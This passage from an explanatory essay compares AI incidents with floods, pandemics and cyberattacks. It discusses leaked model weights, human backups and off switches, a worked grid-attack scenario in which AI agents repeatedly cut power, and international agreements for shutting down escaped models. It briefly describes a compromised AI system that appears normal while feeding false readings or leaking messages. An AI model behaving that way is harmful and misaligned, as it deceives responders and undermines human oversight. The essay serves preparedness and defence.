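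Headcount will also become a less useful measure of an operation's capability as AI does more of the work. More agents took part in the OpenAI incident than there are people in a tier 5 operation. The agents had nothing like a state's infrastructure or its years of preparation, but they cost far less than 1,000 specialists. The tiers will need regular revision, as the design-basis threat does.

### Copies, companies and compromised tools

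RAND's tiers cover the theft of model weights but not its aftermath. Nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them, and RAND identifies at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Officials can still limit the use of a leaked model. Large models usually need commercial data centres, whose owners can remove them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that the effect of takedown requests depends on a model's size and how heavily people use it. A smaller model can run on private machines that officials may never find.

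People can rebuild after a flood and return to something like normal life, but a plan for a leaked AI model has to include permanent measures, such as fixing the software flaws the model can exploit and screening DNA orders more strictly for dangerous sequences.

Governments have their own satellites and river gauges, so they don't depend on a private company to tell them about a storm. With AI, as Chatham House points out, companies hold most of the information about what systems can do and how they fail, and most systems run on private infrastructure that the authorities can't see into. The Deepwater Horizon spill is a closer precedent than a flood, since BP had the data on the well and the engineers to plug it. An AI plan therefore needs a legal power to demand information quickly. Outsiders can also monitor publicly available AI services for unusual behaviour, as financial regulators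 monitor markets, but this gives only a partial view.

In an AI incident, responders may depend on the same systems that have failed. A storm can cut off their phones, but they will notice that at once. A compromised AI system may seem to work normally while it gives false readings or passes their messages to the attacker. In the talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Maharaj, a researcher with a background in ecology, argues that there should always be a working human backup. Without one, Maharaj doubts that anyone would use an off switch, because turning the system off would be too disruptive. Organisations can prepare by keeping enough staff who know how to do the work without AI and by holding some exercises with the AI tools switched off.

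### The case for treating AI like other disasters

Many natural disasters are less clear-cut than a flood. COVID-19 crossed borders worldwide, and doctors recognised it only after it had begun to spread. New variants partly escaped immunity from vaccines and earlier infections. Experts still disagree about how many people it killed. Official figures put the deaths at more than 7 million, while estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million.

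Human hackers also adapted to defences long before AI could help them, and governments already have agencies to deal with them. All-hazards plans cover many of the consequences, such as losing electricity, water or ways to pay for food.

These are good reasons to build on existing emergency services instead of creating a separate system for AI. They are weaker reasons to trust a single upper limit, because the British influenza scenario failed even though a virus can't deliberately work around a plan. Viruses change through chance mutations, and a new variant usually takes weeks or months to spread, whereas an attacker can try something new within minutes of seeing a defence work.

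### One power failure with two causes

An example makes it easier to judge how much of a plan still applies when the cause changes. A region loses its electricity in January, either because a storm has brought down the lines or because criminals have used AI agents to break into the grid's control systems and open its circuit breakers.

| Step after the storm | What changes after the attack | Does the step survive? |
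|---|---|---|
| Hospitals start their generators and postpone less urgent care | Nothing | Yes |
| Councils open warm shelters and deliver water | Nothing | Yes |
| Volunteers check on people who use medical equipment at home | Nothing | Yes |
| One official takes charge and gives regular updates | The official also needs advice from cyber security staff | Yes |
| Responders use ordinary phones and email | They need separate radios, because the attackers may read or block messages | No |
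| The grid company borrows repair crews from its neighbours | Neighbours may keep their crews in case they are next, and the company also needs software specialists | Partly |
| Engineers reconnect each area once they have repaired its lines | They must first secure the controls or switch to manual operation | No |
| The company publishes a map of which areas will get power next | The map could help the attackers choose targets | Partly |
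| Engineers use the damage to estimate when power will return | They can't make a reliable estimate while the attackers still have access | No |

Responding to the attack also requires work that a storm plan would not include, such as finding and shutting down the computers that run the agents.

The steps for looking after people still apply after the attack, but most of the steps for restoring power have to change. After the storm, engineers might reconnect a quarter of the region each day and finish in four days. Suppose they work equally fast after the attack, but each night the agents cut power to half of the area that has it. The share of the region with power is 25% at the end of the first day, 37.5% at the end of the second and about 44% at the end of the third. It never rises above 50% unless someone shuts the agents out.

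A hospital that has planned for the four days that storm repairs take could therefore run out of fuel. Someone should warn its managers as soon as officials suspect an attack, so they can start saving fuel on the first day.

Power can still be restored quickly after a deliberate attack. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies, cutting power to about 225,000 customers, and flooded a call centre with fake calls. Workers restored the supply within about six hours, largely by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A grid company that had automated its substations and let those workers go would need another way to restore power.

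### Coordination that people had to build during a crisis

Shutting down the agents in this example might require help from power companies, AI developers, cloud companies and several governments. Chatham House compares three earlier crises and concludes that people cope best when they can use institutions, expertise and monitoring that already exist.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers and understood how a failing bank could bring down others, but they still had to improvise. The US Congress voted down the first version of a bank rescue programme and passed a revised one four days later. The G20 group of large economies became the main forum for coordination, and governments turned an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum, into the stronger Financial Stability Board. Regulators later began to score the world's largest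 banks, and those above a set threshold now automatically face stricter supervision.

When WannaCry struck, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was only months old. Private firms led the early response, and experts shared information effectively through informal contacts. But central advice reached hospitals too late, and some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying an internet domain name. The attack cost the health service £92 million. The government later centralised its response to cyber crises, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act.

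The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020, but it couldn't make countries cooperate. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures, China on strict controls, and New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus. Governments competed for vaccines and argued about where the virus came from. Chatham House finds that the world still has no strong system for handling other threats that cross borders.

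Three cases, chosen because they differ, can't prove a general rule, and people still dispute how well the financial rescue worked. Chatham House also focuses mainly on which crises lead to lasting international rules, not on how many people a response saves. But its conclusion is plausible for emergencies too, since an organisation that already has staff, powers and contacts can act sooner than one that governments still have to create.

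The players in RAND's exercise disagreed about who caused an AI emergency. If countries did the same, their response could resemble the one to COVID-19. Chatham House suggests that the existing network of national AI safety institutes could host teams of experts who respond across borders. It also recommends drafting agreements before anyone is ready to sign them. For example, American officials had a text on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

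Governments could draft an agreement on shutting down escaped AI models in the same way. They would need to include the countries that host the data centres as well as those that develop the models. During the financial crisis, many poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them. A country that had no part in writing a shutdown agreement might reasonably refuse to switch off its data centres when another government asked.
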